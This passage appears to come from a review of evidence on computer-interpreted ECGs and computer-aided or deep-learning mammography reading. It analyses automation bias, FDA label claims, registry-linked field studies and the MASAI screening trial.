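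Later experiments found similarly mixed effects. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), correct computer suggestions raised readers' accuracy and incorrect ones substantially reduced it. Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Radiologists reading mammograms are also prone to follow wrong suggestions, according to *Augmentation or erosion*.

The largest of these experiments, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), reports only the average. In it, 892 people, from medical students to trainee cardiologists, read the same 30 ECGs twice, first alone and then with the computer's report. With the report, accuracy rose by 15.1% and each reading took 52 seconds less. Every professional group improved. Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone was seeing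 the ECGs for the second time. Tsai's design avoided this problem.

A wrong computer reading can also influence treatment without changing how the doctor reads the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave residents an ECG either with or without an erroneous computer reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those who had seen the erroneous reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The experiment used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases. Still, it suggests that a study which counts only the wrong readings that doctors fail to correct will understate a program's influence.

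However, most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they did not trust computer readings. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several recalled teachers telling them to ignore the printout. A doctor can sincerely distrust the readings and still accept a plausible printed diagnosis at the end of a routine appointment.

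### Thirteen years of edits at one hospital

Many hospitals store both the program's original report and the version that a doctor signed. The difference between them seems to offer a measure of the program's reliability that a hospital can track for years without extra data collection. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions for 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which used GE's Marquette 12SL program. Doctors had changed 31.3% of the reports.

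The team counted any difference in wording as an edit, so the total includes correct statements that doctors rephrased. It also leaves out errors that doctors overlooked, so it is not an error rate.

Edits to particular statements are more informative. Doctors deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. "Electronic ventricular pacemaker" appeared in 446 reports before the doctors' review and 2,036 after it. The pacemaker figures are strong evidence of a weakness in the program, because a doctor can confirm that a patient has a pacemaker without relying on the ECG. The infarct deletions are harder to judge, because many of those patients may have had no independent test for an old heart attack.

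The share of edited reports fell from 42% to 18% over the whole period, but not steadily. The table shows this share alongside the share of ECGs that the program's two latest versions read.

| Period | Reports edited | Read by version 22 | Read by version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | under 1% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | 72% | 0% |
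| 2019–20 | 21.7% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 25.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 2% | 98% |

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the decline, but the timing fits only the last part of it. Edits became much more common between 2013–14 and 2015–16, as version 22 was replacing older versions. They then fell by more than half by 2019–20, when version 22 was still reading most of the ECGs. Version 23 was in use by then, but it can't account for the drop. Even if doctors had edited none of its reports, they would have edited only about 25% of the other reports, compared with 48% four years earlier. The last fall, from 26% to 18%, coincided with the switch to version 23, so better software could explain it.

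Doctors may instead have become more willing to accept the program's readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. The most senior group, with over 36 years, edited 28.4%, so editing did not simply increase with experience. These figures don't show whether the unedited reports were correct.

A change of staff could produce the same decline even if no doctor changed their habits. Suppose one doctor edits 50% of reports and another edits 15%. If the first reads 80% of a hospital's ECGs, the overall rate is 43%. If the first doctor nears retirement and reads only 10%, the rate drops to 18.5%. A shift like this is quite possible at Cedars-Sinai, where eight of the 104 doctors account for half of the ECGs in the study. Those eight had read far more ECGs than anyone else, so the team randomly sampled 10,000 from each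 of them. The mix of doctors in each period therefore depends partly on the sampling. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge they could not account for turnover among doctors or changes in hospital practice.

The patients may have changed too. Edited ECGs had faster heart rates and wider QRS complexes on average, so a period with fewer complicated patients should have fewer edits. A change in the mix of departments is an unlikely cause, because the edit rate was nearly the same on general wards (32.1%) as in intensive care (33.8%).

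Two other studies suggest that the choice of patients can matter a lot. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, found inappropriate computer readings in 2.2% of 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups in Japan. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found errors in about 39% of ECGs from 526 Polish adults with heart complaints. The machines and the standards for an error also differed, so patients explain only part of that gap. But within the Polish group, the error rate was 32% for people under 60 and 46% for older people.

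The reason for a decline in edits matters to patients. In a made-up example, every edit corrects an error, and edits fall from 42 to 18 per 100 ECGs. Either the program has improved, or doctors are checking it less and leaving more errors uncorrected.

| Per 100 ECGs | Before | After: better program | After: less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Errors that doctors correct | 42 | 18 | 18 |
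| Errors in the final report | 3 | 2 | 27 |

The hospital's edit rate is the same in the last two columns, but its final reports are slightly better than before in one and contain nine times as many errors as before in the other.

To tell these apart, the hospital would need cardiologists to reread a random sample of ECGs from each period without seeing the printout or the signed report. This would show how many errors the program made and how many remained after review. To separate the effect of better software from that of patients whose ECGs were easier to read, someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same stored ECGs, which requires a degree of cooperation that De Bie and colleagues did not get from manufacturers. Following each doctor's edit rate separately would show how much of the decline came from staff changes. These are ordinary studies, but they need data that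 the edits alone don't provide.

### Which readings need a second look

ECG programs save doctors a lot of work. According to Smulyan's *The Computerized ECG* (2018), computers read more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States. If each reading saved a doctor 20 seconds, that would free over half a million hours a year. Smulyan also says the programs read most normal ECGs accurately. This matters in emergency departments, where staff record an ECG for almost everyone with chest pain and a doctor is supposed to look at it immediately.

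In *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors could delay reading some of these ECGs. The machine labelled about 40% of ECGs recorded on arrival at their Massachusetts hospital "normal" or "otherwise normal". Cardiologists agreed with 96.7% of the 2,275 such readings the team collected, and none of the patients left with a diagnosis of a heart attack or any other acute coronary syndrome. The team concluded that doctors could safely leave such ECGs until they saw the patient, and so be interrupted less often.

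McLaren (2023) instead studied 394 emergency patients who had needed urgent treatment for a blocked heart artery. The computer had labelled the first ECG normal for 16 of them, or 4.1%. Both results can be right. Suppose a department records 10,000 ECGs, the program calls 4,000 of them normal, and 50 of the patients are having a heart attack. If the program calls 4% of those 50 normal, it misses two people. At that rate, a study of 2,275 normal readings would include about one missed heart attack on average, and about a third of such studies would include none.

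The Massachusetts study was also a fairly easy test of the program, because it mainly looked for ST-elevation heart attacks, which doctors diagnose from a pattern on the ECG itself. Some patients with a blocked artery never show the full pattern, and Deutsch and colleagues say their study does not settle what happens to these patients. The researchers also did not follow patients after the visit, so they would not have counted a heart attack that another hospital diagnosed a week later. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, which collects cases of this kind, objects to using a cardiologist's reading as the reference standard at all, since the program and the cardiologist can miss the same faint signs.

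Newer software may find some of these patients. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025) covers 42 people with a proven blockage and at least one ECG that older software had labelled normal. The PMcardio network identified the blockage on the first ECG in 34 of them. However, an expert had already recognised signs of a blockage on an ECG from every patient. The study therefore shows that the older programs missed visible signs, but because it included no healthy people, it can't show how many false alarms the network would raise among patients in a waiting room.

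Specialists who have reviewed the evidence mostly want a doctor to check every reading. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, call overreading by an experienced reader essential, since inexperienced doctors may accept the computer's mistakes. Even GE HealthCare, the manufacturer of the Los Angeles program, repeats the advice in *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, which quotes Schläpfer and Wellens's statement that systematic overreading "is mandatory". Katoh and colleagues agree, and give the example of a 50-year-old woman with dizziness and a heart rate of 35. The computer reported a mild conduction delay, but the electrical connection between her upper and lower heart chambers had failed completely, and she later needed a pacemaker.

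The word "experienced" matters in this advice. Swedish family doctors overread their ECGs but missed nearly half of the false rhythm reports. Requiring a check does little if the person checking can't reliably do better than the program, and there are too few cardiologists to read every ECG promptly.

Lindow and colleagues propose having experts check ECGs where an error would do the most harm. Every Swedish patient who starts anticoagulants already goes through a specialist service, which could have a skilled reader check the ECG before treatment begins. In Kronoberg, the program reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in only about one patient in 13, so the workload would be manageable. This check would catch false reports before they led to months or years of unnecessary treatment. It would not help the patients Katoh and colleagues describe, whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for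 many years because the machine had printed "normal sinus rhythm".

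## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2018

CAD software for mammograms marks areas of the image for the radiologist to judge, whereas an ECG program prints a diagnosis. Researchers can also check CAD results more reliably than ECG diagnoses, because American cancer registries record which screened women turned out to have cancer.

### How the software marked an image

The first product was ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology. The FDA approved it on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. A standard screening mammogram consists of four X-ray films, and ImageChecker scanned each with a laser to make a digital copy. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, reports that scanning all four took about six minutes. The developers had trained the program on only several hundred mammograms.

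It looked for two signs of cancer, calcifications and masses. Calcifications are specks of calcium that show up as bright dots, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign. Masses are larger, and lines sometimes radiate from them. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, a rival product, describes how that program searched for both. Second Look picked out small bright spots, discarded those with the wrong shape and grouped the rest. More than three specks, each within 3 millimetres of another, counted as a cluster. A separate routine searched a lower-resolution copy of the image for bright, roughly round areas. The program then compared all the candidates from one woman's films and kept those most likely to be cancer. The printout marked clusters with rectangles and masses with ellipses.

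The radiologist was supposed to read the films unaided and decide whether the woman needed further tests. She was to look at the CAD marks only after that, and then recheck the marked places on the original films. She could recall a woman she had been about to clear if a mark changed her mind, but she was not supposed to drop a suspicion because CAD hadn't marked the area. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a technical review, stresses this last rule because CAD doesn't mark every suspicious area.

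A radiologist who follows these instructions exactly can only add recalls, so her sensitivity can't fall, although her specificity can. This is the basis for the statement in FDA's summary for Second Look that the potential for missed lesions "is not increased" if radiologists use the product as labelled. But the guarantee also requires her to do her first reading as carefully as she would without the software.

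### The evidence for approval

FDA (1998) said in its approval announcement that ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The manufacturer ran the studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening, radiologists missed another 20 that were found later. About half of those 20 had looked benign. The other half had visible signs that the radiologist overlooked, and the software was meant to help catch these.

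FDA's panel of outside advisers had unanimously endorsed ImageChecker. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports an even more hopeful estimate from William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, who told the panel that the software could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists then identified.

Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) gives the machine's list price as $179,500. It quotes Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, who called the software "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". Later studies tested whether the software improved on unaided reading and whether it matched a second radiologist.

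The best early result from a working clinic came from Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey in Plano, Texas. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* describes their one-year study of 12,860 women. The radiologists recorded one decision before looking at the software's marks and another afterwards. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they found 41 cancers unaided and 8 more with the marks, an increase of 19.5%. Recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of women, or roughly 150 extra recalls, 19 for each extra cancer. The study as a whole had about the same number of recalls per cancer, so on these figures the extra recalls were worth making.

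The design's weakness is its baseline, because a radiologist who knows that software will check her work may read less carefully the first time. Any cancer she then finds with the help of a mark counts as a gain, even if she would have found it herself in a clinic without CAD. The design also can't show a loss, because her first decision is already on record when the marks appear.

*P970058 S003*, a copy of an FDA record, shows that the agency accepted a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker in February 1999. The large field studies came later and from other sources.

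### The claim on the label

FDA has to approve changes to what a maker claims for a product such as ImageChecker. FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for May 2000* (2000) lists supplement S007 to ImageChecker's approval, dated 16 May, as a labelling change "with respect to efficacy", but does not give the number claimed. *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for February 2002* (2002) gives that number, because supplement S012 replaced it. The old claim was that for every 100,000 cancers currently detected by screening, ImageChecker "could result in early detection of an additional 30,500 breast cancers". The new claim was earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers that screening currently detects, in women who had also had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

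The new wording made a smaller and different claim. "Additional" cancers sound like ones that screening would otherwise miss, but the 2002 claim is about cancers that screening does find, and that the software might have helped find at the previous visit. The claim doesn't apply to a woman having her first mammogram, because she has no previous visit.

The old claim is also hard to reconcile with FDA's estimate from 1998. If radiologists miss 20 cancers for every 80 they find, they miss 25,000 for every 100,000 they find, which is too few for the software to find 30,500 more. The two figures may count missed cancers over different periods. R2's own executives gave a much lower number for what seems to be the same software. Diagnostic Imaging's *new version r2 technologys cad system clears fda* reports that they estimated 14,200 extra early detections per 100,000 for version 2.2, while FDA's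 page gives 30,500 for that version.

Another claim followed within months. AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002) reports that the FDA approved the statement that ImageChecker reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%. These percentages all have different denominators.

| Date | Claim for ImageChecker | Cancers used as the base |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Almost 8 more found per 100 | All cancers, found or missed |
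| May 2000 | 30.5% more found early | Cancers found by screening |
| February 2002 | Up to 23.4% found earlier | Cancers found by screening in women with a recent earlier mammogram |
| October 2002 | At least 33.6% fewer missed | Missed cancers |

The last percentage is the largest, but it is a share of only the cancers that radiologists miss. If they miss 20 cancers in 100, a third of those is about 7, slightly less than the gain announced in 1998.

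### How earlier mammograms produced such figures

The label figures came from retrospective studies. Researchers looked at women whose cancer had just been diagnosed and collected their previous mammograms, which a radiologist had read as normal. They then checked whether the cancer was already visible and whether the software marked it.

FDA's summary for MammoReader, a third product, gives the full calculation. (Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (P010038)* reproduces the summary under the rival product's name.) Three radiologists examined the old and new films of 327 women with cancer. They judged whether the cancer was visible on the old films and, if so, whether they would have recalled the woman once someone had pointed it out. The researchers weighted each case by the share of radiologists who said yes.

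| Radiologists who would have recalled her | Women | Cancers marked by the software | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 41 | 2/3 | 27.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 26 | 1/3 | 8.7 |
| Total | 165 | 106 | | 75 |

The makers concluded that nearly a quarter of these women (75 of 327, or 23%) could have had their cancer found earlier, by 14 months on average. ImageChecker's 23.4% probably came from a similar count, since its claim covers only women with an earlier mammogram. The 95% confidence interval, 19.4% to 27.4%, is about what a sample of 430 women would give.

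The MammoReader radiologists knew where the cancer would appear, which makes a faint shadow look more suspicious. Second Look's makers instead had a panel of three radiologists read 377 earlier mammograms without seeing the later ones. At least one of the three wanted further tests for 313 of the women. In 177 cases, the suspicious spot was where the cancer later appeared, and the software marked 62.7% of these. Weighting the marked cases by the panel's agreement reduced their count to 80.3. Dividing that by the 306 missed cancers that might have been visible gave a 26.2% reduction in misses. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) later reported a study with the same case numbers.

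In its summary, the FDA calls 26.2% a minimum. Some of the assumptions behind it are cautious, but the calculation generously assumes that a radiologist in an ordinary clinic would order tests as readily as the panel did. At least one panel member wanted tests for 83% of the women (313), and in 136 of those cases no suspicious spot matched the later cancer. In the same company's study of routine screening, radiologists wanted further tests for only 17% of women. The calculation also treats a correct mark as if it stood alone, when in a clinic it would be surrounded by false ones.

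The FDA recognised some of these limits. In its MammoReader summary, it warned that the 23% figure may be too high because the radiologists were not blinded, and noted that the study did not measure how many more cancers a screening programme would find.

An experiment in which radiologists could see the software's marks gave a more modest result. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that appeared between screenings. CAD raised the share of readings in which they identified the cancer from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised their recall rate for women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered plainly overlooked, but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs.

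### Payment came before field evidence

In 2001, three years after CAD was approved, radiologists still used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

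Payment probably wasn't the only cause of the rise in CAD use. Clinics were replacing film with digital mammography in the same years, and CAD is easier to add to a digital system because the images don't need to be scanned. But new field evidence can't explain the rise, because the first large study of cancer outcomes did not appear until 2007. By then CAD was well on its way to becoming standard practice, and clinics that dropped it in response to an unfavourable result would have had to give up equipment they owned and income they received.

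### Fenton's study of 43 facilities

To avoid verification bias, researchers need to count the cancers that one clinic missed and another hospital found later. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network, makes this possible by linking mammography records to regional cancer registries.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) used the consortium's data from Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. They had complete records for 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, read at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time, and all seven chose ImageChecker. The table compares those seven facilities before and after they introduced it.

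| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms read with CAD, radiologists recalled 31 more women and doctors took about 3 more biopsies, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Chance could easily explain the rise in sensitivity but not the fall in specificity. Across all 43 facilities, after adjustment for differences in patients and radiologists, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

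Supporters of CAD had reasonable objections. Radiologists had read only 156 of the cancers with CAD, so the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77% to 89%. The facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, so their radiologists were still learning which marks to dismiss. The product was also changing. *P970058 S006*, another copy of an FDA record, shows a change to the product's design or specifications in April 2000, and R2's marketing manager told Diagnostic Imaging that version 2.2 marked 20% fewer lesions.

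The study was not randomised either, and the facilities that bought CAD had younger patients and less experienced radiologists than those that didn't. These differences matter for the AUC comparison, which includes all the facilities, but much less for the table, because patients and radiologists at the seven facilities were similar before and after they began using CAD.

### Lehman's larger study

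Lehman and colleagues used a much larger dataset from the same consortium, covering five registries and 66 facilities. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it. Cancer registries recorded 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening.

Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD to allow for learning.

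That answers the objections about small numbers, inexperience and film. The later study also did not find the higher recall rate that Fenton and colleagues had found. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, or newer software may have made fewer of them. Neither study shows which explanation is right, but CAD did not increase the number of cancers found in either one.

One objection is that sensitivity can understate the benefit of CAD, because a cancer that would surface only after follow-up ends is counted only if the radiologist finds it. Suppose 100 women in a group have a cancer that would come to light within a one-year follow-up, and the radiologist finds 80 of these cancers. CAD then helps her find 10 more that would otherwise have surfaced after 18 months. Those 10 are added both to the cancers she found and to the total, so her sensitivity rises only from 80% to 82%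 (90 of 110), although she has found an eighth more cancers.

The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms avoids this problem. A 20% gain would have raised Lehman's figure from 4.1 to about 4.9. The smaller group contained more than 500 detected cancers, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a gain that large. Over the long run, though, even this measure could miss a benefit. If CAD led to each cancer being found one screening visit earlier, the rate would rise at first and then return to its earlier level, and the benefit would appear as smaller tumours.

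The one sign of earlier detection was that radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 compared with 0.9 without it. In this condition, the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It often appears as calcifications, which CAD detects better than masses. It is uncertain whether finding more of it helps women, since some of these growths would never have become dangerous.

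The most troubling result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between users and non-users. In this comparison, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

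This result is less secure than the main one. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of those would have come from women with cancer, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to around 15 cancers. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so their unaided readings were exceptions and could have come from a different clinic or an earlier year. The adjustments listed for this comparison do not include the year. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup, though they conclude in their abstract that CAD "may result in missed cancers". The data are strong evidence that CAD gave no large benefit, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

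### One reader with CAD against two without

In England, two readers commonly examine each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reports a trial at three centres that tested whether CAD could replace one of them. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both methods. Of every 30 women, 28 were assigned to both, so the two methods could be compared on nearly every mammogram.

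When two readers and one reader with CAD examined the same women's films, the two readers detected 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader detected 198. The single reader recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers. A screening programme could therefore use CAD to free a second reader for other work, but it would recall 5 more women per 1,000.

The 227 cancers seem to be those that at least one of the two procedures found. If so, each procedure found about 28 that the other missed, and the trial's sensitivity figures leave out any cancer that both missed. The trial's figures are not comparable with the consortium's, which include cancers found later.

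The trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it can't show directly how much CAD contributed. The FDA's Second Look summary cites studies in which a second reader raised sensitivity by 5% to 15%. If a second reader raised it as much in England, CAD must have helped the single reader by a similar amount. But if single readers there were already nearly as good as a pair, CAD may have added very little.

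CAD's apparent value thus changes with the alternative.

| CAD compared with | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| The same reader moments earlier (Freer and Ulissey) | 49 with CAD, 41 before | 7.7% with CAD, 6.5% before |
| The same clinics before they bought CAD (Fenton and colleagues) | 4.20 and 4.15 per 1,000 | 13.2% and 10.1% |
| Other mammograms read without CAD (Lehman and colleagues) | 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups | Specificity almost equal |
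| Two readers (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*) | 198 and 199 of 227 | 3.9% and 3.4% |

The results are compatible because they compare CAD with different alternatives. The last row is relevant to a British programme deciding whether it can do without a second reader. The second and third rows are relevant to an American clinic with one reader, deciding whether to pay extra for software. Sickles had expected CAD to be better than no help but worse than a second radiologist. In the trial it matched a second radiologist, but in American practice researchers found no improvement over working without it.

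The settings may explain part of this. The English readers recalled fewer than 4% of women, compared with around 10% at Fenton's facilities, so there may have been more decisions for CAD marks to change. They were also in a trial and had a reading procedure to follow. American radiologists used CAD year after year, and nobody in either consortium study checked whether they still read the films before looking at the marks.

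### Why so many marks helped so little

A CAD program marks most cancers. In the Second Look studies, it marked 85% of the cancers that screening had found. But radiologists already find most of these without it, and a mark can help only if it is on a cancer the radiologist has overlooked.

Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most favourable assumption, radiologists would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened. The software would make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks in the same 1,000 women. In the MammoReader study, the program made 1,099 marks on 300 routine examinations, nearly all of them presumably false. That rate is in the upper part of the range.

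The radiologists in that study read an average of 2,818 mammograms a year. At Lehman's rates, a radiologist reading that many would see about three useful marks a year among 5,600 to 11,000 false ones. She would have to dismiss nearly all the marks but still reconsider her reading for the three useful ones. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of marks, and someone who dismisses that many will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

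The software also performed worst on the cancers that radiologists most needed help finding. MammoReader marked 74% of the earlier cancers that all three radiologists considered worth a recall, but 46% of those that only one did. It tended to mark what human readers also found suspicious, which limits how much it can add to their judgement.

CAD can also do harm by failing to mark a lesion. In a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), summarised by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when CAD left it unmarked. This is a form of automation bias known as an error of omission. The instructions forbade radiologists to treat an unmarked area as cleared, but couldn't stop them from becoming less vigilant when the printout was blank.

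These gains and losses can cancel out. In a made-up example, a radiologist reading alone finds 85 of 100 cancers, and the software marks 85 of the same 100, independently of which ones she finds.

| | Cancers | Found alone | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 85 | 72 | 75 |
| Not marked | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 |

The software's marks help the radiologist find three cancers she would have overlooked, but she misses three she would otherwise have caught because the software didn't mark them. Her sensitivity stays the same, even though the outcome changes for six women. Tsai's trial with ECGs showed the same pattern, although the gains were larger.

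Radiologists may also have ignored the software, which would explain the equal detection rates in the main comparison by Lehman and colleagues. They cite a reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD marks had no overall influence on interpretation. But ignoring the marks would not explain the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists, if that result is real.

### Payment and risk class after the field studies

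A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, cited by Lehman and colleagues, found that CAD increased recalls without a significant gain in cancers detected. Even so, the share of the consortium's screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, partly because of the move from film to digital. In 2017 new billing codes included CAD in the price of a mammogram, so clinics no longer earned a separate fee for using it.

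On 21 February 2020, FDA moved ImageChecker down to class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule that places such software in class II is reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. In 1998 the product had needed premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route, and Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 hoped this requirement would keep smaller competitors out. A risk class reflects how much control FDA thinks a device needs to be reasonably safe and effective, so the change does not mean FDA found that CAD had proved useful.

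The rule requires makers to show that their software improves readers' performance in the intended population when readers follow the instructions. Makers must also describe the intended reading procedure and warn of situations in which the software may fail. But the rule accepts a reader study as one of the possible tests and does not require follow-up through cancer registries. A maker can therefore meet the rule with a study in which radiologists read the films first and consider every mark, even if radiologists in clinics do not keep doing so.

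## Deep-learning mammography readers since 2020

Newer mammography software scores the whole examination rather than only marking suspicious areas, as CAD did. Some screening programmes use that score to decide how many radiologists will read the examination.

### From marks to scores

CAD developers wrote many of their programs' rules by hand, whereas the newer programs use deep learning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the German company Vara. Its developers trained neural networks on more than 2 million images, which they labelled normal, benign or malignant using radiologists' reports and biopsy results. They confirmed the normal labels by checking the women's later screenings.

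The program scores each image, accounts for any earlier mammograms, and combines the results into one number between 0 and 1. A screening programme can use that number to assist radiologists, replace one of two readers, or sort examinations into those that need one reader and those that need two.

Published sensitivities for these programs can differ greatly depending on which cancers the researchers count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's program on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, and 54.1% when they added cancers found over the next 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity on the broader count was 43.7%. The program flagged a quarter of the cancers found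 between screening visits, but it located the lesion in only 58% of those, and a flag in the wrong place may not lead a radiologist to the cancer.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of such software in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI-supported process. A program called Transpara rated each woman's risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk examinations while one read the rest. The program also gave the radiologists decision support.

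Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), according to *Augmentation or erosion*. Reading workload fell by 44%.

Most of the workload saving follows from the sorting rule. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 means high risk. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that one version gave a 10 to 10.1% of Norwegian examinations. At that rate, reading those examinations twice and the rest once would take 1,101 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. A program that assigned the same share of 10s at random would save as much work, so the saving is not evidence that the program reads well.

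### Cancers that surface between screenings

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next visit. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and have a worse prognosis.

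*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's results on interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93). The trial's protocol allowed up to 20% more interval cancers before AI-supported reading would count as worse. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that limit. Science Media Centre Spain describes the result as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

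The trial's sensitivity figures need similar care.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | about 8.0 | about 6.8 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI-supported group had 1.2 more known cancers per 1,000. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that the other group had these cancers too, but they were still undetected at the end of the follow-up. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. If the gain was mostly early detection, the AI-supported group should have fewer cancers than the other group at the next screening.

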